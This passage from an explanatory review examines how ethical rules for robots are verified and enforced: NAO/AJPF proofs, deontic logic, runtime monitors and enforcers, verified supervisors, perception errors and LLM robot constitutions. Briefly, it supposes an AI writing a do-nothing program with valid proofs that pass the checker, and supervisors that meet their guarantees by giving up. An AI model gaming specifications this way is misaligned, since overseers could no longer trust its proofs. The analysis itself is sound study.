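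The limit of three tasks is harder to defend. Bremner and colleagues argue that three is enough because the ethical layer generates three extra tasks when the controller's suggestions are too dangerous. However, the layer adds these to the controller's suggestions, and in the "save human" trial the robot compared five tasks. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives more than 10²⁰ combinations by the same count, far too many to search this way.

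A short argument covers any number of tasks. The program chooses a task only if it beats every other one, so the three properties must hold between the chosen task and each alternative. But the argument is worked out by hand from the program's definition, and AJPF did not check it.

### The checked model and the running program

AJPF examined a translation of the NAO program. Bremner and colleagues wrote BDIPython, a library for writing BDI agents in Python, and a second program that converts the agent's rules into Java data that AJPF can use. The converter accepts only simple rules, whose action part cannot contain loops or "if" statements, and treats the rest of the Python program as part of the outside world. Python has no official mathematical definition, so the researchers had to specify for themselves how the rules run in the model.

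They chose this approach because they had learned from the 2015 verification how hard it is to extract an accurate model from Python code embedded in a larger program. Automatic translation avoids the mistakes people make when they rewrite a program by hand, but the translator itself could contain errors that no check of the translated rules would reveal.

The proofs also don't cover the calculations behind the comparisons. In the model, H(t₁, t₂) is an input, and AJPF tries every value it could have. On the robot, Python code calculates it from distances and a threshold. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in that code, the robot would prefer tasks that left the human closer to danger, and all three proofs would still hold. The paper itself contains a reversed formula, which shows how easy this mistake is to make. The trials provide evidence against such an error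 in the robot's code, because a robot with reversed comparisons would not have blocked the human's path.

However, the trials don't exactly match the proof. The researchers verified the version of the rules that applies when a human has given an order, including the extra rules for ties. Of the five trials they report, two involved an order and one used the extra rules, but none involved both.

Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle large searches, the main drawback of checking real programs, even though it did not check the real program. They recommend building a model checker that works on Python directly, or adapting AJPF to Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java's virtual machine.

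### Acting for the right reasons

One objection to all three proofs is that they establish too little. The program is written to choose the best option according to a ranking, and the proof confirms only that it does so. Bremner and colleagues reply that in an unpredictable world the most anyone can show is that an agent's "actions are taken for the right reasons". Fisher similarly writes in workshop slides that verifying such an agent establishes "what it tries to do and why it decided to try".

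This reply has considerable merit. When a robot blocks someone's path in a trial, it may do so because the person is in danger or because its route happens to cross theirs. Checking every combination of inputs rules out such coincidences. The 2015 grid also shows that a proof about outcomes is worth little when the model of the world is poor.

But acting for the right reasons normally involves more than choosing consistently with one's beliefs. Suppose a fault made the NAO's simulator always predict that the human would be safe. The robot would never step in, and people would walk into danger, yet all three properties would still hold because no task would appear worse for the human than another. A lifeguard who never looks at the water may sincerely believe that nobody is drowning, but few people would say the lifeguard stayed in the chair for the right reasons. People are partly responsible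 for how they form their beliefs, and none of the verified properties concerns how the robot forms its own.

The reply also assumes that the specified reasons are right, although Bremner and colleagues say that Asimov's laws are not a viable code of machine ethics. It would be more accurate to say that the program acts for the reasons in its specification. In their conclusion, they say their system is believed to be "the first formally verified ethical robot", and a footnote limits this claim to a simple laboratory scenario. They verified a translation of the system's decision rules against three fictional laws, for at most three tasks.

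### Logics of obligation

The properties so far describe what a program does, and leave it to the reader to infer that it ought to. *Deontic logic* expresses duties directly. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which uses it to write rules for handling personal data, gives the standard operators: O(φ) means that φ is obligatory, P(φ) that it is permitted and F(φ) that it is forbidden. Forbidding something is the same as requiring its absence, so F(φ) ≡ O(¬φ). A *deontic temporal logic* adds operators for time, such as G for "always", which means the same as □. A care robot's rule about privacy could then be:

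G(undressed → F(film))

The main advantage of a deontic logic is that it can state a second duty that applies once the robot has broken the first, such as the firefighting drone's duty to fly home if it misses the deadline for its alarm. By contrast, if a robot never calls for help after a fall, the formula □(fallen → ◇call) is false, and it doesn't specify what the robot should do next. Logicians call these second duties *contrary-to-duty* obligations, and simple deontic logics produce contradictions when used to express them. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that automates several logics without this weakness. The paper also notes that the operator E in the aircraft verification resembles the obligation operator.

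According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which deals with the obligations of autonomous vehicles, most deontic logics lack algorithms for automatic verification. One workaround is to put the duties into the model instead of the formula. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) build a model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then check it with ordinary temporal logic.

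Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, report that Priya and Rao used a deontic temporal logic and a theorem prover to check fairness and explainability in two systems: COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and one that predicts loan approvals. They add that Ghosh and Smith have since extended the approach to changing surroundings and groups of agents, using an uncrewed aircraft as the example.

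These logics make a specification more expressive, but someone still has to decide which actions are forbidden and recognise when one occurs. Drechsler and Plump illustrate this with an assistant that must not manipulate its user. Their decision program reads a true-or-false value for whether an action is manipulative. If other software wrongly labels emotional pressure as honest advice, the program's decision will be formally correct but inappropriate. They therefore describe any such guarantee as relative to the chosen specification and model of the world.

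Their program improves on the aircraft in one respect. When two actions violate the same principles, it reports that the ethical model does not determine which to choose, so that a person can be asked or a principle added. It would do this for the choice between the road and the field with power lines.

### If proofs become cheap

For the NAO robot, Bremner and colleagues replaced an earlier system's numerical scores with comparisons, partly because arbitrary numbers create too many states for a model checker. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar compromise across the field, where systems that use explicit symbols and rules are often easier to verify, but machine learning usually scales better.

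AI is now reducing the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic, which worked with the company Theorem, says that such verification used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read them all, because a small program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

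Applying these methods to an ethical layer could remove several limits of the NAO verification. A general proof can cover any number of tasks without searching the combinations. It can also include the calculations with distances and thresholds that AJPF treated as inputs. A proof about compiled code covers the instructions that the processor executes, so it does not depend on a translation of the source program. Python programs would need an extra step, because they normally run through an interpreter. OpenNET reports that the project also generated an interpreter for a subset of Python and applied a verification tool to it.

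Even these proofs have limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specified starting points in the libraries and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and that they rely on a model of the processor and operating system. They establish that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Hardly anyone disputes that software should do this, and the project could convert existing tests into specifications. No comparable set of agreed tests exists for deciding whom a robot should rescue first.

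Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. For an ethical layer, an AI system could write a program that never chooses a task, along with valid proofs that it satisfies all three properties for Asimov's laws, and the proof checker would accept them.

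## How are ethical rules enforced while the robot runs?

Model checking takes place before the robot runs, but engineers can also check the robot's behaviour while it operates. A *monitor* watches the running system and reports when it breaks a rule. *Runtime enforcement* goes further by changing actions that would break a rule.

### From watching to intervening

Many robots run on ROS (Robot Operating System), a platform that lets a robot's programs send each other messages. The tool ROSMonitoring places monitors between these programs. According to *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), a monitor can record messages for later analysis, or check each message as it arrives and publish a warning that the robot's other software may react to. It can also filter messages, and only this enforces a rule, because a message that breaks the rule never reaches its destination.

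Filtering is harder for long tasks such as driving to another room. ROS calls these "actions" and handles each one through five communication channels, so a filter that only deleted a message could leave the requesting program waiting for a reply. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) adds filters that can reject a new task or cancel one already accepted, and send back a valid reply in either case.

Filters suit prohibitions because they block messages, but they cannot make a robot fulfil a duty, such as calling for help, if it never tries to. Duties require an enforcer that can start actions itself.

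### One event, from sensor to robot

SLEEC@run.time, the framework in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, is an enforcer of this kind. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The robot's nine SLEEC rules run as an *abstract state machine*, a formal model made of "if condition then update" steps that a computer can execute directly. Engineers therefore analyse the same model that is later used to make the decisions.

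Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions:

1. The monitor reads the robot's sensor data and turns it into the conditions that the rules mention. "The user is not exercising" and "the user did fewer repetitions than expected" become true.
2. The change triggers the enforcer, which runs the rule model for one step.
3. The model returns an obligation, in this case to encourage the user.
4. The executor translates the obligation into tasks, such as speaking a sentence. The robot's own task manager carries these out ahead of anything it had planned.

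The rule behind this decision has a default and three defeaters. When the user is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute, unless the user did too few repetitions, unless the robot has already encouraged the user, unless the exercises have caused physical problems. SLEEC@run.time follows Troquard and colleagues in nesting these exceptions, which gives:

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problems | Obligation |
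|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show next exercise after 1 minute |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the user |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the user what to do, on the screen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

If a patient finishes every repetition and then reports chest pain, the first line of the rule applies and the robot prepares the next exercise. If a patient stops early because of pain, the robot first offers encouragement. The researchers chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they say the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. But obligations take priority over the robot's planned tasks, so the rule could still require the robot to show the next exercise even if the ordinary software had suspended the session.

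If the last true exception decided instead, as Getir Yaman and colleagues intend, the nurse would hear about the pain in every case.

The mealtime rule has the same structure. Its last exception requires the robot to alert the nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but it comes after exceptions for patients who are asleep or in REM (dreaming) sleep. A patient who is awake, late for the meal and at risk therefore only gets a reminder to eat. A consistency check would not detect this, because the rule doesn't contradict anything.

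### Four interviews and 750 test cases

The four experts who validated the rules were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC methods. The researchers interviewed no patients or nurses. The academics generally considered the rules correct and effective, and one added a rule that the robot encourages patients who complain of tiredness unless they have asked to exercise in silence. They disagreed about why the robot must not share medical data without consent. Two thought the rule protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the legal explanation. The final rules still have the order of exceptions described above.

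The researchers then tested the software on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it returned the expected obligation every time. After conditions changed, the obligation took 76.1 milliseconds on average to reach the robot, and 104 milliseconds at most. Running the rule model took under 2 milliseconds of this, and the surrounding software and the wireless network took most of the rest.

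In these cases, a test program on a small wheeled robot replaced its perception, motors and speech. The program supplied the conditions directly, and no patient or exercise was involved. The expected answers came from the rules' semantics, so a reminder to eat would count as correct if a case described an awake patient at risk of low blood sugar. The 750 matches are good evidence that the framework decides correctly under this set of rules. The paper describes them as showing that the framework enforces ethical principles effectively, but that would also require evidence about the robot's behaviour and about the rules.

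To test how the method scales, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each and up to 20 clauses per rule. The time to run the model grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. This growth hardly matters for the care robot, whose nine rules have 23 clauses in total. The model ran in under 300 milliseconds for about half of the artificial sets, the largest of which had 1,200 clauses.

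Finally, they ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed when the rule required it. This showed that the framework can drive a real robot. But the prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the exercise rule's one-minute rest or the requirement to alert a nurse if a sleeping patient has not woken within five minutes.

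### A verified supervisor for an unverified robot

SLEEC@run.time relies on testing to show that its enforcer works. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) instead uses formal proofs for a supervisor that can stop a wheeled robot while it inspects a nuclear waste store. The supervisor's single rule concerns safety, but it works like an ethical governor because it can block the controller's commands. The controller is unverified standard navigation software that estimates the robot's position and plans routes with probabilistic methods, which sometimes produce unsafe movements.

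The supervisor is a BDI agent with one plan. When it comes to believe that an obstacle is too close, meaning within 5 centimetres, it sends a stop signal and then records the belief that the robot has stopped. A separate program normally passes the controller's speed commands to the wheels, but replaces them with zero after a stop signal. The researchers proved one property of each program:

- **The agent**, checked with AJPF: □(B too_close → ◇B stopped)
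- **The override program**, modelled in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool: after a stop request the output speed is zero, and otherwise the commands pass through unchanged.

The original requirement was that the robot stop "immediately". AJPF cannot express such timing, so the proved property is only that the robot stops "eventually". This difference is important because a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres in each tenth of a second of delay.

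The agent's property is also weaker than it looks. The agent itself adds the belief "stopped" after sending the signal, so the property would still hold if the brakes failed and the robot rolled into a wall. The verification environment printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". Unless other code supplies "too close", the agent never has the belief that triggers its plan, and the property holds trivially.

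The override program is written in Python, but the Dafny proof is about a model of it, and the two may not match. According to the paper, the program lets the robot drive again once stop signals cease, but in the model a stop lasts until another message cancels it.

The trials provide the missing evidence that the robot stops. In a simulated waste store, the supervisor intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the route planner. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, including while it was driving, and it stopped every time. They do not report how many trials they ran.

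The supervisor can still miss problems, mostly because it shares a laser scanner and computer with the controller. A fault in either device could disable the controller and its safeguard together. Benjumea and colleagues plan to give the final version separate hardware and duplicate sensors. They also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped beside a hazard.

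### Supervisors generated from a specification

Engineers can have software generate a supervisor from a specification instead of writing one and then verifying it. This method, *reactive synthesis*, treats the problem as a game in which the supervisor chooses the robot's next action and the environment determines whether it succeeds. A specification is *realizable* if the supervisor has a strategy that meets the specification's guarantees whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. The resulting supervisor is correct by construction, though it may still need further checks.

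In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated supervisors for a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a drone, and compared different ways of writing the same task.

A specification can represent actions with a separate true-or-false variable for each one, or with a single number that identifies the current action. The numbered version needs fewer variables and, in one comparison, was usually faster to solve. It reduced the average solving time for the simpler version of the delivery task from 449 to 149 seconds, but increased the average for the river puzzle from 54 to 91 milliseconds.

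The more serious errors concerned *liveness*, the requirement that something good eventually happens. No supervisor can guarantee a delivery if every attempt to move fails, so the specification has to make some allowance for failure. One version assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed. It uses a "pending" flag that switches on when the robot attempts an action and stays on until the action succeeds. For each action, the assumption is:

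□◇(¬pending ∨ completed)

This assumption means that, again and again, either nothing is pending or an attempt has just succeeded. The supervisor has to reach its goal only if the assumption holds, but it also controls whether to try again. If it stops trying after a failure, the pending flag stays on and no attempt can succeed. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor satisfies its specification without reaching the goal.

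This happened in the simpler version of the delivery task, where all 44 supervisors generated with the pending flag contained a trap from which they could never complete the delivery. In one of them, the robot could keep trying to put an item down forever and never move again. A care robot specified in this way, on the assumption that repeated emergency calls eventually connect, could stop calling after the first failure and still satisfy its formal guarantee. Requiring the supervisor to retry pending actions did not remove the trap in the delivery task, because that requirement also did not apply when the assumption was false.

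Conner and colleagues therefore built an auditor that searches each generated supervisor for such traps, dead ends, and violations of the rules for starting actions and reporting their outcomes. They also recommend a different liveness requirement, under which the supervisor must keep either reaching its goal or encountering failures. All the supervisors they completed with this requirement passed the audit. The requirement guarantees success only if the failures eventually stop. Passing the audit means that the goal always remains reachable, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach it.

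Two of the drone supervisors were flown on more than a dozen flights in total. When the drone's position tracking dropped out, the flight software reported a failure, and the supervisor landed the drone and switched off its motors as planned. If the flight software had wrongly reported success, the supervisor would have continued the mission without violating its formal guarantees.

### When two people want the robot

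An enforcer may also have to decide between people. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* has a robot settle such conflicts by negotiating with itself on behalf of both users. In its example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Each user has ranked reasons for giving someone priority, from 1 to 5:

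| Reason for priority | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Has a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Is in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| Is elderly | 2 | 4 |

The robot makes offers for each user in turn, revealing one more reason each time. It accepts an offer if the revealed reasons score higher, by the receiver's own rankings, than all of the receiver's reasons together. Bob's offer, "elderly", scores 2 for Alice, against 7 for her own two reasons, so the robot rejects it on her behalf. Alice's counter-offer, "small child", scores 5 for Bob, against 4 for being elderly, so the robot accepts it on his behalf and continues to the bathroom.

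The order in which the robot reveals reasons can affect the result. Suppose the robot is serving Bob when Alice interrupts, and it first reveals that she is in a hurry, which scores only 3 against Bob's 4. Under the rule as printed, the negotiation then ends because Bob has only one reason, and the robot falls back on first come, first served. Bob keeps the robot, although he would have given way if he had known about the child.

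The researchers tested the framework in simulation with ten fictional users. Each pair negotiated twice, taking turns as the one who interrupts, for a total of 90 cases. Every outcome matched the answer the researchers had worked out by hand from the users' rankings and circumstances, and decisions took 1 to 2 seconds. As with SLEEC@run.time, this is evidence that the program applies the preferences it is given as intended, but not that real users would accept the results or that adding up rankings is a fair way to compare needs. The researchers propose user studies with real preferences as a next step. They assume that users are mostly honest about their circumstances, although the robot would verify some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass.

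### What an enforcer cannot supply

All of these systems act only on what other software reports. In SLEEC@run.time, the robot is in an "ethics-respectful" state when no rule is triggered, on the assumption that the rules are complete. If a patient keeps exercising on a sore knee without mentioning it, and no sensor detects the problem, no rule is triggered, so the robot is formally in a respectful state while it helps the patient make the injury worse.

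Enforcement also cannot undo harm. The framework distinguishes states that corrective actions can put right from states that they cannot. For example, one rule forbids the care robot from giving a patient's medical data to an unauthorised person. If it has already read the data aloud to a visitor, no later obligation can make them private again. For a rule like this, the enforcer has to act before the message goes out, because a monitor's warning afterwards would come too late.

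An enforcer also cannot find a permitted action where none exists. When the home robot's fire and fall rules conflict, as they still can after the repair, blocking the call breaks one rule and allowing it breaks the other. Designers have to specify in advance what the robot should do in such cases. If a patient wants the door closed for privacy when the room is at 26 °C or above, the rehabilitation robot asks for permission to leave it open. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door, calls a nurse and does not start the session. The drone's designers likewise specified a recovery landing for failures during flight, because a drone in mid-air cannot simply switch off its motors.

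## What happens to a proof when the robot misperceives its surroundings?

A verified decision program gets its facts from other software. In the home robot ALMI, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, "a person is on the floor" comes from software that interprets sensor data, and "the person assents" comes from a spoken exchange. Much of this software is trained on examples. A typical component is a *classifier*, a neural network that takes an image or a recording, scores each possible answer, and outputs the highest-scoring one. Some of its answers will be wrong, and the decision program usually can't detect which.

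If the classifier misses a fall, everything proved about the program remains true, but the person gets no help.

### A perfect rule with imperfect inputs

Some assumed numbers give a sense of the scale. Suppose a fall detector catches 95% of falls, an assent detector judges 98% of people's answers correctly, and the program applies the fall rule without error. If the two detectors err independently, the robot responds correctly in

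0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

or about 93% of falls. Out of 1,000 falls, it misses 50 and misjudges the answer in another 19. No proof about the rule can improve this figure, because the calculation already treats the program as perfect.

Whether the two detectors' errors are independent matters little here, since the figure would be 93% if the errors never coincided and 95% if the assent detector erred only when the fall detector did. Differences between conditions matter much more. If a sixth of falls happen at night, a fall detector that catches 95% of falls overall could be catching 99% of those in the daytime but only 75% of those at night.

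Engineers can often catch more falls by making the detector more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. If the detector checks once a minute and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, the robot would ask a healthy resident "Are you okay?" about ten times a week.

### Designing around measured errors

One response is to measure the classifier's errors and take them into account when designing the robot's behaviour. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. In its main example, a robot travels between waypoints while another moving machine may cross its path. At each waypoint, a neural network predicts whether the two will collide, and the robot either continues or waits. The robot must have a probability of at least 0.9 of finishing its journey without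 a collision.

The method has three steps:

1. Engineers run the network on test cases with known answers and count its errors. They count separately the cases that pass a confidence check, which requires the network to give its answer a probability of at least 0.8.
2. A tool adds the error rates to a model of the robot that had assumed perfect perception.
3. A search tries different probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. The probabilistic model checker PRISM identifies the settings that meet the requirement. The engineers keep those with the best trade-offs between safety and journey time.

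The researchers counted these results:

| True situation | Confidence check | Network predicts collision | Network predicts no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| On collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Not on collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right 95% of the time if the check passed and 50% of the time if it failed. A prediction of "no collision" was wrong in 0.7% of the cases that passed the check (180 of 25,275) and in 4% of those that failed it (353 of 8,924). The controller can therefore continue when a "no collision" prediction passes the check and wait more often when it fails. The check does not catch every dangerous error, since 180 missed collisions passed it.

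In simulation, controllers that used the confidence check came closer to the results possible with perfect perception. A second check brought a smaller improvement. Controllers designed as if the network were always right performed differently than predicted.

The guarantee still allows a collision on one journey in ten, which the researchers accept because they assume that collisions are not catastrophic. It also depends on the test cases representing the robot's working conditions. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method so that it builds a new controller when the perception network is updated, but someone must first notice that the conditions have changed and collect suitable data.

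### When the light changes

A perception error can lead to further errors, because the robot acts on it and then sees the world from a different position. Closed-loop analysis therefore models the whole cycle of sensing, deciding and moving. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies it to an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. In the model, a table of measured error rates replaces the camera and its neural network.

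A single table can hide differences between lighting conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, made separate error tables for bright and dark images. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two successive periods, if it was at least 90% likely to start on the line and facing the right way:

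| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The risk figure in the combined table is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. An engineer who saw only this figure would not know that the system works fairly well by day but is unusable at night.

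Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the probability of failure in each period is at most ε, whatever the conditions, then over k periods it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 1%, the bound reaches 63% after 100 periods. The true risk may be lower, but for a robot that works in a home for months, the bound is useful only if ε is very small.

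These models draw a new perception error at every step. But a camera's successive images are often almost identical, so a network that mistakes a person under a blanket for laundry may repeat the mistake until someone moves the blanket. Drawing a new error at each step could therefore make a missed fall look easier to recover from than it is.

### Verifying the network itself

Error tables treat the network as a black box. *Neural-network verification* analyses its internal calculations instead. A common property is *local robustness*, which for a network f and an image x requires that

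f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

This means that no sufficiently small change to the image can change the answer. The answer can still be wrong, since a network can robustly classify a person as laundry. Watson and colleagues add that such verification generally works only for modestly sized networks, and that realistic sensors are hard to model.

To verify a complete system with a camera, engineers need a model of what the camera would show. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small neural network to produce these images for a vehicle with automatic emergency braking, given the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. The verifier takes a range of conditions and calculates limits on the possible images, then on the controller's responses, and finally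 on the vehicle's movements.

Their procedure resolved all of an earlier version of the braking test, which used a different image generator. The best previous tool had left 38% of it unresolved. On a version with colour images, for which nobody had reported verification results, it resolved over 80%. "Resolved" means the procedure either proved a set of starting states safe or found a failure among them, so the proportion proved safe may be lower. The researchers trained their image model on simulated camera images, and they state that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

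In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) measure perception errors in trials instead of modelling the images. They then use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to set a limit that new errors will probably not exceed. In the simplest version, an engineer sorts the errors from N trials and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 trials and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error, and a new error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger. The engineer then calculates every position the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the limit.

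A single limit for all situations would often be too loose, because a camera image may blur at high speed but not at low speed, so Geng and colleagues set separate limits for different vehicle states. This gave tighter predictions than an earlier method on a standard control problem and a one-tenth-scale racing car. The probabilities still apply only if new journeys resemble the measured ones.

Other researchers try to deal with perception errors while the robot is running. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect, and considers how to correct the real perception software's output so that the whole system stays safe. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents monitors that are learned from data and guaranteed to converge to an ideal monitor. In experiments, these monitors were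 more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives.

### Facts that no sensor measures

Measuring a classifier's error rate requires test cases with known answers. People watching a recording of a possible fall can usually agree on whether someone is on the floor, but for dignity, distress or consent, someone first has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

A later event can sometimes show whether a system judged a person's state correctly. The second DeepDECS example is a system that alerts inattentive drivers in a partly automated car. Its network uses data such as eye movements and heart rate to predict how a driver would respond to a request to take over. Attentiveness is hard to observe, but researchers can ask drivers to take over and observe their response. Physical measurements can also be a good enough substitute for the person's state. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*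 describes a robot that hands a table leg to a co-worker only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right, which together are close to what "ready to take the leg" means.

Consent is harder to recognise. A speech recogniser may identify "yes" correctly 98% of the time, but a frightened or confused person may say it without understanding the question, so the 98% in the worked example could be the accuracy for words rather than for consent. Calinescu and colleagues note in their account of ALMI that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. If a robot replaced its record of consent after every exchange, one misheard word could cancel a refusal that the resident had maintained for weeks.

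Assadi and Inverardi's distress score, which determines whether the robot opens the curtains, raises a similar problem. It includes heart rate and body temperature, so a calm resident with a fever could score as distressed. A more accurate thermometer would not help, because the temperature reading is already correct. Better sensors and classifiers can improve behavioural compliance, but whether a high score should count as distress is a question of ethical adequacy.

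### Can a world model be accurate enough?

A *world model* predicts how a system's surroundings will appear or behave. In 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed an approach to AI safety called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The model can include uncertainty, and the proof can put a limit on the probability of harm.

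Critics doubt this can work in complex physical settings. Andrew Dickson argued in the same year that proofs about the physical world would at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods.

The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can show that a model includes everything relevant. A model that allows for a wide range of lighting covers dusk and glare, but it does not cover a mirror that makes a fallen person appear to be in another room unless the modeller thinks to include mirrors. If the model instead allows the camera to show anything, nobody can prove that the robot will notice a fall. Akinwande and colleagues describe the same conflict between making a model realistic and keeping it simple enough to verify.

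Tests in a world model are more convincing when they find a failure than when they find none. Engineers can try to reproduce a failure on the real machine, and Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which such failures also occurred in reality. If the verifier finds no failure, the model may leave out whatever would cause one. The five-by-five grid was likewise too crude to predict the e-puck robots' real results. Geng and colleagues write that the validity of learned image models as substitutes for real surroundings "remains in question".

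The supporters have a better case in controlled settings. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that geometry-based models work well for tasks such as runway landing and lane keeping but struggle in unstructured surroundings. On a taxiway, engineers can measure the light and stop the aircraft when it gets too dark. Homes are much less structured. The critics' doubts are well founded there, because none of these studies verified a robot that has to recognise falls, refusals or distress among real residents.

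Stopping is also a poor fallback for a robot that has a duty to help. If a care robot shuts down whenever its surroundings differ from its model, a person who falls at such a time gets no help from it. The robot could call a human carer instead, but the resident would then have to accept more interruptions and less privacy.

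## Can ethical rules bind a robot whose actions are planned by a large AI model?

The decision programs that researchers have model-checked contain a few readable rules and take a limited set of inputs. Many newer robots instead get their plans from a *large language model*, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and often images. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, for example, one model talks to people and plans the steps of a task, while a *vision-language-action model* turns images and instructions into motor commands (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

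Engineers cannot read the reasons for a decision from a large AI model as they can from a BDI agent. The model's input can also be almost any sentence or picture, so a tool like AJPF cannot check every case. Some researchers instead write the rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them, while others use separate software to check the model's plans against logical formulas.

### Rules in the prompt

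Google DeepMind introduced the *robot constitution*, a list of rules that a language model receives with its instructions, in a system for collecting training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe how more than 20 robots at a time worked in four office buildings over seven months and made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. Nobody listed the tasks in advance. At each new scene, the system goes through these steps:

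1. A model that can interpret images describes the scene and names five objects in it.
2. A language model, with the constitution in its prompt, proposes tasks.
3. A language model receives the constitution again, along with a description of each available way of controlling the robot. It either assigns each task to one of these or gives a reason for rejecting it.
4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random.

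Some of the rules are adapted from Asimov's laws. Others require the robot to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, and some describe its physical limits, such as having only one arm.

The third step catches some mistakes from the second, but it is not an independent safeguard. If language models tend to misread a rule, the proposal and the check can go wrong in the same way. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that even correctly prompted models "have no guarantees on safety". They therefore added conventional robot safety controls, and one person usually supervised three to five robots.

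### Generating a constitution from pictures

Ahn's group wrote its constitution by hand, which limits it to dangers that someone thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to produce the rules instead. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. They used one model to generate a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator to add it to the picture. They then used the first model to generate situations for the new picture, write desirable and undesirable instructions for each situation, and write rules against the undesirable ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

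This produces thousands of overlapping rules. In the most successful method of combining them, a program goes through the list and keeps a rule only if those already kept do not cover it and it does not appear to create an ethical conflict. A language model can then invent a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer and rewrite the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human, which could prohibit life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

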